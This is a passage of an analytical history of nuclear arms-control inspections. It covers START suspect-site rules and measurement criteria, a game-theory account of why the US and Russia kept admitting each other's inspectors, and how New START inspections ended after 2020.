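This reply is strongest if the list included most of the places where secret assembly would have been easy, but three plants were probably too few for that. The Soviet Union had other factories with halls large enough for a missile, and a government could have converted an existing hall without changing how it looked to a satellite.

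Obtaining motors for a secret assembly plant would have been harder than finding a building for it. The plant needed a regular supply of first-stage motors, and the treaty's data named the places where each side made and stored them. A violator could have built a second motor plant, though its widely spaced buildings and test stands might have revealed it, or diverted motors from a declared plant. The American negotiators had considered diversion, and noted in their commentary that workers could build motors into partial stages and ship them to covert assembly sites. Satellites could observe the declared motor plants, but a covered railcar carrying a motor to Votkinsk might look much like one carrying a motor somewhere else.

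The rules on motors therefore strengthened the weakest part of the defenders' reply, which concerned unlisted plants. A motor in the wrong place would have been a violation even at an unlisted plant, and a photograph of one would have given the United States a specific reason to request special access. Without such evidence, American inspectors had no way to check unlisted plants.

Inspectors could cover the listed plants much better than they had covered INF sites. They could visit each of three plants twice a year, using six of the 15 inspections in the shared quota and leaving nine for missile bases. A production line would also have been harder to remove than a single missile. In nine hours, a plant manager might have got a motor out of the gate before the movement restrictions took effect, but he would have struggled to clear every motor and partly built stage from a working assembly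 hall.

The limit of two visits a year created a different weakness. After the second visit to a plant, its managers knew that inspectors could not carry out another suspect-site inspection there until the next treaty year. Inspectors could reduce the problem by saving the second visit for late in the year, which kept a surprise inspection possible for longer but meant fewer early checks.

On balance, the list was a sensible way to stop a few capable plants from becoming missile factories, as long as the United States did not treat finding no violations there as evidence about the rest of Soviet industry. It was a poor substitute for the broader right that Reagan and Gorbachev had described in December 1987. New START, signed in 2010, had no list of suspect sites, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

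## START inspections in practice, 1994–2009

The START inspection protocol, published by the U.S. State Department, allowed suspect-site inspections to begin on May 19, 1995. Inspectors could then visit the few listed plants, and the protocol specified in detail what they could look at inside.

### A visit to Zlatoust

An American team checking Zlatoust, the Russian plant that worked on submarine-launched missiles, for secret assembly of mobile ICBMs would have followed the timetable that INF short-notice teams had used. It called for 16 hours' notice before landing, naming the site four to 24 hours after the expected landing, and arrival at Zlatoust within nine hours of the time set for naming it.

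Seven kinds of inspection used the same 16-hour notice, so the Russians could not tell from the first message that the team wanted to see a factory. Until the team leader named Zlatoust, they also had to be ready to open missile bases and submarine ports.

Within an hour of the time set for naming the site, the Zlatoust plant had to stop letting out large covered objects and any vehicle, container or launch canister large enough to hold a mobile missile's first-stage motor. The ban lasted until the end of the opening briefing, which could take up to an hour. The INF restrictions had lapsed when the inspectors arrived, so under those rules a truck might have left during the briefing.

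Before the briefing ended, the leader had to assign at least two of the team's ten inspectors to check departing vehicles. If he forgot, vehicles could leave freely. As under the INF Treaty, the rest of the team had 24 hours to inspect the plant, or up to 32 if the escort agreed, and could watch the perimeter and the large doors of buildings.

Inspectors had the right to examine the whole area inside the boundary marked on the site diagram, subject to the rules on size, but nothing beyond it. If a plant consisted of separate areas joined by roads, the roads did not count as part of the site, and inspectors had no right to look into a truck on one of them until it drove into one of the areas. A truck that had left an area before the movement restrictions began could in principle have waited on the road until the inspectors went home.

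After completing its report, the team could go on to another site served by the same airport, which INF short-notice teams could not do. The leader had to say during the first hour at Zlatoust that the team intended to continue, but he did not have to name the next site until 12 hours after the paperwork was finished. Russia then had 18 hours to take the team there directly. A team could therefore inspect both a suspect plant and a missile base after a single flight, although a data update inspection at the base would count against the same quota of 15. Each side could carry out only one suspect-site inspection at a time.

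### What the inspectors could open

Inspectors did not open buildings, vehicles or containers themselves. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*, an annex to the protocol, required the escort to show that these did not hold a mobile missile, a first stage or a first-stage motor. The escort chose how to show this but had to satisfy the inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as placing the burden of proof on the host.

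With a sealed crate, for example, the escort would probably start by letting the inspectors measure it, since this revealed the least. If the crate was too small to hold a motor, its inspection was over. If it was large enough, the escort had to open it or take out its contents. If the inspectors looked inside and still could not tell what the crate held, they were entitled to have the contents removed and to measure them.

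Inspectors checked buildings in much the same way. The escort could end the check by showing that a building, or its widest door, was too small for a motor. Otherwise, he had to let the inspectors view the entire interior from a place he chose, which could be outside the building. If they saw a truck inside, they could ask about it, and then about any crate it held. The host could therefore keep inspectors out of a workshop if they could see all of it from the doorway and nothing in it was large enough to be or contain a motor.

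Inspectors had to bring the right tools, because if the escort chose a procedure they could not carry out, the escort did not have to offer another one. This applied whether they had left the equipment behind or it had broken through no fault of the host. The rule may be why the equipment lists look generous. The U.S. State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allowed an American team five 30-meter tapes, ten 3-meter tapes, two measuring sticks and ten plumb bobs. A Russian team could bring five 30-meter tapes, five shorter tapes and four plumb bobs.

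### The 97 percent rule

Inspectors could ask to see inside something only if each of its dimensions was at least 97 percent of the corresponding dimension of a reference cylinder based on a first-stage motor. The U.S. State Department's *Size Criteria to Be Used During Inspections and Continuous Monitoring* gives the SS-25 cylinder as 7.4 meters long and 1.80 meters in diameter. The smallest container that inspectors could ask about therefore measured:

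0.97 × 7.4 = 7.178 meters long

0.97 × 1.80 = 1.746 meters wide and high

The parties later added a second cylinder, 6.9 meters long and 1.86 meters in diameter, for a newer Russian missile, the RS-12M Variant 2. Its thresholds were 6.693 meters and 1.804 meters. A container at a Russian plant had to meet both thresholds for at least one of the missiles, not the length threshold for one and the diameter threshold for the other. The table applies the rule to three imaginary crates.

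| Crate (length × width × height) | SS-25 | RS-12M Variant 2 | Open to further inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.20 × 1.78 × 1.78 m | Large enough | Too narrow | Yes |
| 7.00 × 1.78 × 1.78 m | Too short | Too narrow | No |
| 7.00 × 1.85 × 1.85 m | Too short | Large enough | Yes |

The first two crates differ in length by only 20 centimeters, yet the escort would have had to account for the contents of the first and could have refused to open the second. Inspectors could examine the third crate only when the parties added the newer missile.

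The parties also agreed on a measuring procedure, because a few centimeters could decide whether a crate was opened. Inspectors measured each dimension at least twice, continuing until two readings were within one percent of each other, and then averaged those two. For example, if they measured a crate's length as 7.20 and then 7.16 meters, the average was 7.18, just over the SS-25 threshold. If the second reading was 7.14, the average was 7.17, too short for the crate to be opened.

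At American plants the reference missile was the much wider Peacekeeper. Its cylinder was 7.4 meters long and 2.3 meters in diameter, and a container had to be at least 2.231 meters wide and high before Russian inspectors could ask to see inside. A crate 2 meters wide and 8 meters long would have been open to inspection at Zlatoust but not at Aerojet's plant in Sacramento. The Peacekeeper was the reference because the inspections concerned mobile missiles, and it was the only American missile that counted as mobile. Russian inspectors therefore had no right to look into a container just large enough for the first stage of a Minuteman, the other American land-based missile.

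Russian inspectors could get around this at Hill Air Force Base, which START also listed as a missile repair facility and so opened to data update inspections. The size criterion for those inspections was the Minuteman cylinder, 6.3 meters long and 1.68 meters in diameter. A data update inspection counted toward the same quota as a suspect-site inspection but let the Russians look into smaller containers, so they had little reason to inspect the repair areas at Hill as a suspect site. The Americans had no such advantage at Russian sites, because the size criteria there were the same for both kinds of inspection.

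### What the host could keep to itself

The size rule helped the inspectors but also protected the host. An engine for a small missile, an electronics cabinet or a file of drawings was too small to reach the threshold, so the host could keep such items in closed containers during an inspection. Other rules limited what inspectors could learn from what they did see.

Inspectors could speak to people at the plant only through the escorts, who had to include representatives of the plant. Groups of inspectors talked to each other over radios or telephones that the host supplied and controlled, and they used the host's telephones to call their embassy. The escorts decided where inspectors could go when the protocol gave no specific right of access. Inspectors could not interfere with or delay the plant's work beyond what the protocol required. They wore civilian clothes and a badge. Reporters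 could film them at the airport, but neither side could let journalists follow them into a plant.

The escorts could impound equipment at the airport, as they could under the INF Treaty. If the team leader disagreed, both sides wrote down their views, each kept a copy, and the governments could discuss the dispute later. In the meantime, the equipment stayed in storage that neither side could enter without the other.

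Inspectors needed satellite navigation receivers to confirm that they had been taken to the missile silo they had chosen, since many silos look alike from the ground. The host supplied the receivers because one brought from abroad might have had other equipment hidden inside it. But the host could have tampered with its receivers, so the parties agreed on reference points at the airports, with known coordinates, where inspectors could test the receivers before setting out.

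The host again operated the camera, but START let the inspectors look through the viewfinder first to check that the object was in the frame and in focus. The host could take test photographs and keep them.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the rules for warhead inspections allowed the host to cover the warheads on a missile before inspectors saw them. The covers concealed the warheads' design, but inspectors still had to be able to see that the missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. Inspectors could examine the covers beforehand and measure the rigid ones. They then had up to 15 minutes to view the front of the missile. If the host removed the front of the missile from its silo or submarine tube for viewing elsewhere, up to two inspectors could look into the launcher for up to a minute.

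If the inspectors counted too many objects, the host could claim that one was not a warhead, but had to prove this to the inspectors' satisfaction. Showing that the object gave off no nuclear radiation would not have been enough, because the treaty's definition of a reentry vehicle did not require it to contain a nuclear weapon.

The visiting side would have been much less willing to accept these protections if the host could also have chosen the inspectors. START let each side list up to 400 inspectors and revise the list once every 21 days, adding up to 30 names each time. The other side could reject an inspector only because of a criminal case or an earlier expulsion. Russia could limit what an American engineer saw, said and carried, but it could not reject him for knowing too much about rocket motors.

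### The first inspections, and the missing count

The two sides could carry out baseline inspections from February 28 to June 28, 1995, the 85th to the 205th day after START entered into force. Inspectors checked the first declared counts at missile and submarine bases, bomber airfields, depots, repair shops and test ranges. Each side could run up to ten inspections at once, including those of newly declared sites.

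A baseline inspection was more thorough than later routine visits. At a base for road-mobile missiles, the host had 18 hours from the start of the inspection to bring back launchers that were out on the road. The team could then visit the maintenance area and all of the base's "restricted areas", the small zones where the launchers were normally kept. During a later data update inspection, the team could visit the maintenance area and only one restricted area, which its leader chose after arriving. Inspectors could also read the unique identifiers on missiles, except those in silos, and compare them with the host's records.

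The rules for baseline inspections did not cover production plants, so Zlatoust and Petropavlovsk, which were listed only as suspect sites, had no baseline inspections.

The State Department's START documents do not give the number of inspections each side carried out between 1995 and 2009, or how many of them were suspect-site inspections. The quotas allowed each side at most 15 data update and suspect-site inspections combined per year, or 225 over the treaty's fifteen years. If a side had always had three suspect sites to visit and had inspected each one twice a year, the most allowed, 90 of the 225 would have been suspect-site inspections. The real number was probably much lower, because each inspection at a plant left one fewer for bases with missiles ready for use.

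They do show that the parties kept the rules for suspect sites up to date, adding a new missile to the size criteria, taking one plant off the list and redrawing the boundaries of two others. Governments might do this for a right they seldom use, so the updates are weak evidence that inspections took place, but better evidence that both sides still thought the list mattered.

The list could also grow. A party had to add any plant that began making long-range missiles at least as large as its mobile ICBMs, unless the plant had permanent monitors or the parties agreed otherwise. It also had to add any plant at which permanent monitoring had ended. Pavlograd was added under the second rule in 1995, and the Peacekeeper plant at Promontory should have been added under the same rule in 2001. Neither rule would have exposed a secret plant, since the owner had to declare it first.

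### Redrawing the boundary at Sacramento

On June 17, 1997, delegates from the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan met in Geneva as the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission and initialed a new boundary for the Sacramento suspect site. The text is in the U.S. State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements (“S” Series)* (2002). A diagram dated March 1, 1996 replaced one dated April 1, 1992. Inspectors lost the right to enter the parts of the plant outside the new boundary, unless those parts fell within another inspection site.

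The United States needed the other parties' agreement to make this change. The 1992 boundary stayed in force until they agreed, more than fifteen months after the date of the new diagram. The published statement gives no reason for shrinking the site and does not describe the excluded areas. The Russian delegates had seen both diagrams and could judge what inspectors would lose, but the diagrams are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was access to a parking lot or to a large workshop.

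The commission approved ten other boundary changes that day. Of the eleven changes, eight were to American sites, including Hill; two were to Pavlograd and one was to a Russian bomber base. All the new American diagrams bore the same date, so the United States had evidently reviewed its sites together. The parties may also have found it easier to approve a large batch that gave several of them something than to argue over each boundary separately.

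The agreement on the Pavlograd suspect site shows how a host could shrink a site without hiding anything. Ukraine stated that every building it was excluding from the site would remain part of a neighboring missile-destruction facility, where inspectors could still visit it. At F.E. Warren, a missile base in Wyoming, the United States declared that it had already destroyed the excluded buildings. At the Vandenberg test range in California, the buildings were still standing, but the United States said it would no longer use them for missiles covered by the treaty, and the parties kept a right to inspect the excluded areas.

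The Sacramento statement does not describe any buildings and cites a different paragraph of the rules from these three. This may mean that the excluded land held no buildings that the treaty required the United States to show on the diagram. In March 2000 the parties were more cautious about a change at the submarine weapons depot at Silverdale, in Washington State. That agreement could take effect only 30 days after a team had visited the buildings to be excluded from the site, and any party could stop it by raising questions about their contents.

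### Disagreements on the spot and in the capitals

START let both sides complain during an inspection. If an inspector broke the rules, the escort could tell the team leader, who had to prevent it from happening again. If that did not settle the matter, the escort could put the complaint in the inspection report, and the team leader could reply there. Inspectors had the same right against escorts. Neither side could stop the inspection to wait for an answer.

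As with INF inspections, the inspection report did not determine whether a party was complying with the treaty. The American government's *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis* makes this point about inspections of missile destruction.

The treaty documents do not list the complaints that the United States and Russia made about each other's compliance with START, or show how those complaints ended. They reveal more about earlier disputes, because the negotiators wrote some of the lessons into START. For instance, after cutting up SS-23 launchers under the INF Treaty, Soviet workers had welded pieces back onto some of the vehicles, which the Soviet Union wanted to reuse for civilian work. START allowed such reuse, but required the owner to shorten the chassis of each road-mobile launcher by at least 0.78 meters and forbade reattaching the piece.

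Another argument concerned missile canisters. Soviet negotiators repeated the safety objection their side had raised over the SS-20 and treated the canister as an inseparable part of the missile. START therefore did not require the host to remove a missile from its canister before destroying it. If inspectors could not tell what type of missile was inside, the host had to help them in some other way, such as opening a maintenance hatch or cutting a hole in the canister. It had to remove the missile only if necessary.

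The parties also kept adjusting the protocol while it was in force, and by 2002 they had used the commission to change the rules on airports, flight routes, equipment, size criteria and the areas of water around submarine bases. The footnotes to the State Department's edition record each change but not the reasons for it. Some of the changes look administrative. One specified how many diplomats could drive onto Travis Air Force Base to meet a Russian team, and how many hours ahead their embassy had to telephone with their names. Without such an agreement, a guard following his usual orders could have delayed an inspection at the gate.

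### New START drops the suspect sites

START expired in December 2009. New START, signed the following year, had no list of suspect plants, and its inspections also eventually stopped. Its main limits applied to weapons ready for use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, each side could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, whereas START had assigned a fixed number to each missile type.

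Supporters argued that verification should match these limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) describes the new procedures as streamlined, cheaper and suited to the forces the two countries then had. It cites Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who testified that he was "very comfortable" with the verification arrangements as a whole. The center supported the treaty, and Mullen's remark does not show what he thought about suspect sites.

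But the argument about matching the limits does apply to them. START had capped spare mobile missiles at 250, so a secret assembly line could have broken that limit even if its missiles never left a warehouse. New START had no such cap, so a secretly assembled missile was mainly a danger if Russia deployed it, and inspectors at bases could look for that. The United States had also stopped making the Peacekeeper, which had been the only reason for Russian inspectors to search American plants for mobile missiles. Under a new list, Russia would have opened its plants in return for visits to American plants from which it could no longer learn anything.

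Russia, however, was still building mobile missiles, which were still the hardest to count by satellite. A large hidden stock could have let Russia expand its force quickly if the treaty collapsed. Inspectors at declared bases would not have seen that stock, just as INF inspectors had not seen the SS-23s in East European depots.

Losing access to Zlatoust probably mattered little, because many other Russian factories had never been on the list. Losing access to Votkinsk, the main Russian plant for mobile missiles, was more serious. American monitors had been stationed at its gate since 1988. START required a plant to become a suspect site once its permanent monitors left, but they left Votkinsk in the same month that the treaty expired, so the rule never took effect there. New START did not restore the monitors or the right to make occasional visits, so inspections at the plant ended.

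## Why each side kept admitting the other's inspectors, and why it stopped

From July 1988 to March 2020, American and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors visited each other's missile sites under one treaty or another. The only long break was the fourteen months between START's expiry in December 2009 and New START's entry into force in February 2011. During those decades the Soviet Union collapsed, NATO expanded to Russia's border and Russia seized Crimea, and neither government responded by barring the other's inspectors. Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022.

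Reciprocity probably helped to keep inspections going once they had started. Each side had the same right to inspect the other and could expect to lose it if it refused a visit. Reciprocity does not explain why inspections started, and by 2022 it was too weak to stop Russia from ending them.

### Equal rights and unequal burdens

New START gave each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. According to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), each side used all 18 in 2011 and had carried out five more by mid-May 2012. In February 2012 a Russian team arrived in the United States as an American team landed in Moscow. Rose Gottemoeller, the department's acting head of arms control, told reporters that such paired inspections were common. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that if the Russians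 declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one about a day later.

Because inspections came in pairs, if Russian escorts had begun to obstruct an American team, the United States could often have retaliated within days against a Russian team on its own soil. But the two governments would also have finished the year with equal totals if both had wanted to use their full quotas, even if neither was thinking about retaliation. Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty, also had reason to present its first year as a success. Her remark is good evidence that each side could retaliate quickly, but weaker evidence that the prospect of retaliation deterred either from obstructing inspections.

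On each side, the same organization sent inspectors abroad and escorted the other side's inspectors at home. According to the Federation of American Scientists, General Major Vladimir Medvedev, who headed the Soviet organization, had worked in Geneva with the group that prepared the final treaty documents. He therefore knew what his inspectors could demand and what his escorts had to allow. If his escorts invented an obstacle for the Americans, his own inspectors might face the same one on their next trip.

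Lieutenant Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard linguist, took part in 34 inspections in the Soviet Union in two years. In a 1990 interview that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, she recalled heat, dust and long waits in airports, with no control over when the team would leave. She had expected a formal reception and was surprised by how hard the Soviet escorts worked to convince the team that they were complying. Some Soviet officers were sad to destroy equipment they had looked after for years, but she never felt that any of them thought the treaty was a mistake. Her account does not show why the escorts were so helpful. They may have been thinking of how Soviet inspectors would be treated in America, or following orders from a leadership that wanted the treaty to succeed.

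Reciprocity had also shaped the rules during the negotiations. Each government drafted rules that its own bases and factories would have to live with, and the most intrusive proposal was dropped in 1987 because of American fears about Soviet inspectors. Hosts could tolerate the rules that remained, since they operated the cameras, arranged the transport and could keep small objects closed. These limits may have done more than fear of retaliation to keep each side admitting inspectors, because neither had promised access that it would later badly want to refuse.

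Both sides had equal inspection rights, but the Soviet Union had more sites to open and so carried more of the burden of hosting. Richter notes that under the INF Treaty the host paid for the visitors' transport, security and medical care. The negotiators had accepted this kind of imbalance throughout the treaty. They agreed on what Richter calls "reciprocity of results", in which both sides ended with none of the banned missiles even though the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many.

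### What a refusal would cost

A simple game theory model shows when the threat of losing inspections is enough to keep a state hosting them. Suppose two states inspect each other every year. Each values inspecting at *b* a year. The burden of hosting is *c* a year, which includes money, disruption and any secrets the inspectors learn. If a state refuses to host, it still gets to inspect that year because the other side reacts too late to stop it. After that, neither side inspects again.

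The state also values the future less than the present. It multiplies anything due next year by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, so a δ of 0.9 means that a benefit next year is worth 90 percent of the same benefit now. If the state always hosts, it receives:

(*b* − *c*) + δ(*b* − *c*) + δ²(*b* − *c*) + … = (*b* − *c*) ÷ (1 − δ)

If it refuses, it receives *b* once and nothing afterwards. Hosting is at least as good as refusing when:

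(*b* − *c*) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to δ ≥ *c* ÷ *b*

The table applies this to two imaginary states. Its last column assumes a milder response: a refusal stops inspections in both directions for only one year. By refusing, a state avoids *c* now but gives up *b* − *c* next year, so a state keeps hosting only if δ(*b* − *c*) ≥ *c*.

| | Value of inspecting (*b*) | Cost of hosting (*c*) | Lowest δ if a refusal ends inspections for good | Lowest δ if a refusal stops them for a year |
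|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| State B | 2.5 | 2 | 0.80 | None is high enough |

Both states have the same rights under the treaty, but the threat of losing them gives A a much stronger reason to keep hosting than it gives B. If both have a δ of 0.7, A keeps hosting, but B refuses because it would get 2.5 by refusing now and only 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 1.67 by hosting for ever. The milder threat does not deter B at all, because B's net gain from the whole arrangement is only 0.5 a year and refusing once saves it 2. A also has a reason not to carry out the harsher threat, because it would lose its own net gain of 2 a year if inspections ended for good.

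Nobody has measured *b* or *c* for the United States or Russia, but the Soviet Union and Russia probably resembled B more than A. Because the Soviet Union was so secretive, it gave up more by admitting inspectors. Its analysts could also already learn a good deal about American forces from Congress and the press, so inspectors had less to add.

How quickly the other side can respond also matters. The model lets a state that refuses inspections keep inspecting the other side for a full year, whereas Gottemoeller's account suggests that either side could have reacted in days. Suppose that B has an annual δ of 0.7 but that A can stop B's inspections after six months. B's discount factor over six months is the square root of 0.7, or 0.84, which is above its threshold of 0.80, so B keeps hosting even though its annual δ and the burden of hosting are unchanged.

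The discount factor also has to allow for the chance that the treaty will not last. A patient state with a δ of 0.95 that sees only an 80 percent chance of the treaty working next year should use 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, which is too low for B to keep honoring the treaty. A state that expects an agreement to collapse therefore has less reason to honor it.

Taken literally, this reasoning doesn't fit the INF inspections, which both sides were still conducting in the last weeks before the right to inspect ended on May 31, 2001. Both sides knew that date in advance. In the last year neither had any future inspections to lose, so each should have refused. Expecting that, each should have refused the year before, and so on back to 1988, so that no inspections ever happened.

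So the threat of losing INF inspections cannot have been the only reason each side kept admitting inspectors. A refusal in 2001 would also have endangered START inspections, which had more than eight years to run. It might also have endangered the billions of dollars that the United States spent under the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1992 on securing and destroying weapons in the former Soviet Union, most of it in Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. If B would also lose other benefits worth *a* per year by refusing, its threshold falls to *c* ÷ (*b* + *a*). With *a* = 1.5, this is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 instead of 0.80.

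These other benefits shrank over time. Twenty years after the aid began, Deputy Defense Minister Anatoly Antonov told the newspaper that the need for cooperation was much smaller and that Russia's economic situation had fundamentally changed.

### The refusal that both sides let pass

INF inspections came closest to breaking down in March 1990, in a quarrel over X-raying missiles at Votkinsk. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, described it in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, published in The Moscow Times. After the White House asked the Kremlin for a pause, a railcar with an unscanned missile went into a nearby inspection building, where inspectors and Soviet guards watched it together. The guards put their rifles on the floor, and the two groups threw a foam football around.

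The factory's managers said the delay had already left them owing the Defense Ministry $27,000 in fines for late delivery, and asked, half joking, whether the Americans would contribute. On March 9 the American site commander asked them to open the canister. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and counted three stages, where an SS-20 would have had two. The Soviet side then sent the car on its way without a scan.

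The United States recorded this as an "ambiguity," though it could have called it a refusal and stopped Soviet monitors from checking vehicles at Magna, Utah. The scanner was in use by the end of the month. The threat in the model, to end all inspections after one refusal, would have been a poor guide to policy here. Both governments wanted the inspections to survive a dispute over one machine, and the treaty let them record the dispute without calling it a violation. The inspectors had also seen the missile, so most of what the Americans needed to know was no longer in doubt, even though they had lost a procedure they were entitled to.

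Lifflander blamed political pressure in Washington for some of the drama and disputed a newspaper report that guards had drawn pistols on the Americans. He helped make the system work and is sympathetic to it, but his account fits the outcome, since a hostile confrontation would have been harder to settle in three weeks.

### Other explanations for the open gates

Factors other than reciprocity may also explain why each side kept admitting the other's inspectors. The Soviet Union had a reforming leader when the inspections began, and both countries were scrapping the INF missiles anyway. Missiles are large and easy to count, satellite surveillance was good, and in later years many of the INF sites were empty. One way to compare these explanations is to check which of these conditions changed when the two sides stopped admitting inspectors.

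In the test-ban talks of 1963, the United States proposed seven inspections a year, which would have applied to both countries. The Soviet government refused, so reciprocity alone was not enough to persuade it. By 1987 the Soviet leadership and its policy had changed, and Gorbachev's politics better explain why inspections began.

Gorbachev's outlook is a poor explanation for why inspections continued. He lost office in December 1991, and his successors admitted American inspectors for another 28 years. They included Vladimir Putin, who said in February 2007 that the INF Treaty no longer served Russia's interests. Russia was hosting New START inspections when Dmitry Rogozin, a deputy prime minister, said that Gorbachev had trusted American assurances about missile defense but the current government did not, according to The Moscow Times.

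INF inspections became easier to accept as missiles were scrapped and bases emptied, especially after 1991, because showing inspectors a former missile base about to be converted to another use revealed little. The last ten years of INF inspections are therefore weak evidence that reciprocity kept each side admitting the other's inspectors, because a host with little to hide had little reason to refuse them even if it feared no response.

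New START is a better test of whether the two sides admitted inspectors because little was at stake. Its inspectors went to bases in daily use and could count the warheads on a deployed missile of their choice. Neither side was about to scrap these forces, yet both hosted inspections from 2011 to 2020. Low stakes cannot explain why they did so, although the rules did reduce the stakes by letting the host cover each warhead.

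The strongest evidence that a state may host inspectors without getting equal rights comes from Western Europe. The five allied countries that housed American missiles all admitted Soviet teams. According to Richter, they had to keep a contact point open around the clock and escorts available at short notice, and they gained no rights under the treaty in return. But they did gain the removal of Soviet missiles aimed at Europe, and their ally, the United States, did have equal rights. Their example therefore shows only that a host can find the wider treaty worth the burden of inspections.

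The size of missiles and the quality of satellites help explain why limited inspections were useful. Inspectors with tape measures could check a declared count without seeing a warhead's design, which raised *b* and kept *c* low. But neither missile size nor satellite quality explains why Russia stopped admitting inspectors, since missiles were just as large in 2022 as in 2019 and satellites had not become worse.

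Satellites may even have made it easier to end inspections, because a government that stopped inspecting would still have satellite images and would lose only what the inspectors added to them. If better satellites cut the value State A gets from inspecting from 3 to 1.5, its threshold doubles from 0.33 to 0.67.

The best case for reciprocity is therefore the period from 1992 to 2020, when inspections continued under governments that did not especially trust each other. The hardest moment came in 2014, during the crisis over Crimea. On March 8, an anonymous senior source in the Russian Defense Ministry said that Russia would halt New START inspections, according to the timeline in *New START Treaty*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group. Four days later, a White House official, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, said that tensions over Ukraine need not obstruct the treaty.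 In May, the House of Representatives voted to bar the Pentagon from spending money on New START until Russia complied with its other obligations.

Neither threat ended the inspections, and in December Antonov described the treaty as alive and being fulfilled. Reciprocity could explain this, because each side would have lost its own access by stopping. The events of 2014 don't show whether this was the reason or whether, more simply, the inspections had become routine and neither president cared enough about them to interfere.

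### The 9M729 dispute

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile at a range the INF Treaty banned. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied the charge and said the missile could fly only 480 kilometers, just under the treaty's 500-kilometer limit. It also accused the United States of installing missile-defense launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles.

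By then neither side had had the right to inspect under the INF Treaty for thirteen years, so the dispute does not show whether reciprocal inspections work. Reviving the old inspections might not have settled it, because they covered sites declared in the 1980s and a new missile could have been somewhere else. The two sides also disagreed about the missile's range, and inspectors could not have learned how far it had flown in a test by measuring its canister.

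Russia exhibited a missile launcher and canister near Moscow in January 2019. The United States stayed away, arguing that a stationary display could not establish the missile's range. Russia's offer of access therefore did nothing to ease the dispute, which was about that range.

Without inspections, the United States also had no minor treaty right it could withhold from Russia in response. It could complain, impose sanctions, develop a similar missile or leave the treaty. The Trump administration withdrew on August 2, 2019, five years after the first public accusation. The withdrawal was reciprocal in a sense, since Washington argued that it should not obey a ban that Russia was breaking. But it ended the ban for both sides and gave Russia no reason to give up the missile.

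New START inspections continued while the INF Treaty was collapsing. According to NTI, Andrea Thompson, the State Department's senior arms control official, said in February 2019 that both countries were complying with New START. Each government could accuse the other of bad faith over one class of missiles and still admit its inspectors to bases for another, so the end of INF does not by itself explain the end of New START inspections.

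### How the New START inspections stopped

The United States and Russia halted New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Neither had refused the other's inspectors, so neither had a reason to retaliate. They kept exchanging data, and in February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years with no new conditions, although no inspector had visited a site for almost a year. Both evidently thought the treaty worth keeping without inspections, at least for a time.

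The pause still removed one of reciprocity's advantages. While inspections were running, a government that wanted to stop them had to turn a team away. After March 2020 it only had to avoid agreeing on a restart date. Inspections can resume after a long interruption, as they did in 2011 after the fourteen-month break between START and New START, but the two governments had just negotiated a new treaty together then. In February 2022, while inspections were still paused, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

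On August 8, 2022, while the United States was trying to restart inspections, Russia announced that it would not allow them. The Russian Foreign Ministry blamed the travel restrictions that Washington had imposed after the invasion of Ukraine, saying that they created "unilateral advantages for the United States" and effectively deprived Russia of its right to inspect on American territory. American officials replied that their sanctions did not prevent Russian inspectors from coming.

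Russia's complaint was about reciprocity. It saw no reason to host inspections if it could not conduct them. In the model, even partial doubts about access could matter. Suppose State B thinks its team will be able to inspect with probability *p*. An average year is then worth 2.5*p* − 2 to B. If *p* is below 0.80, this value is negative, and B would lose by hosting however much it valued the future.

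Later events suggest that travel was only a small part of the reason. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission could have tried to solve problems with visas and flight routes, and the two sides had arranged to meet in Cairo from November 29 to discuss restarting inspections. Russia postponed the meeting the day before it was due to start and gave no reason. If Russia had mainly wanted access to American bases, it would have had good reason to go to Cairo and ask for it.

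On January 31, 2023, the State Department announced that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections. Three weeks later, Putin suspended Russia's participation and gave a different explanation for the refusal. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its NATO allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). He also accused the West of helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases. He was objecting to the risk of hosting inspectors, which no change to American visa rules would have addressed.

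Russia's Defense Ministry still promised to respect the limits on warheads and launchers and to keep giving notice of missile tests, neither of which required letting American officers onto a base in wartime. This choice suggests that Russia saw some value in restraint but had come to see inspections as having too many drawbacks, or as a useful concession to withhold.

The United States responded with similar measures on June 1, 2023. According to NTI, it withheld its twice-yearly data, notices about the status and location of its nuclear forces, and technical data from missile launches, and it formally suspended Russian inspections. Washington called these steps countermeasures and described the Russian suspension as unlawful. Russia did not return to the treaty.

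By that time the threat to stop Russian inspections had lost most of its force. Russian teams had not visited an American base for more than three years, and Moscow had shown that it could manage without them. Such a threat works only if the side refusing inspections still wants to carry out its own. In 2014 Russia had carried on, apparently because it still wanted its inspections or did not much mind hosting American ones. The larger American role in the second war most likely changed that balance, but Russia may instead have decided to use the treaty as leverage over Ukraine, which would have looked much the same from outside. The Russian government lent support to the second explanation by saying that it could reverse the suspension if Washington made honest efforts towards de-escalation.

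### Since New START expired

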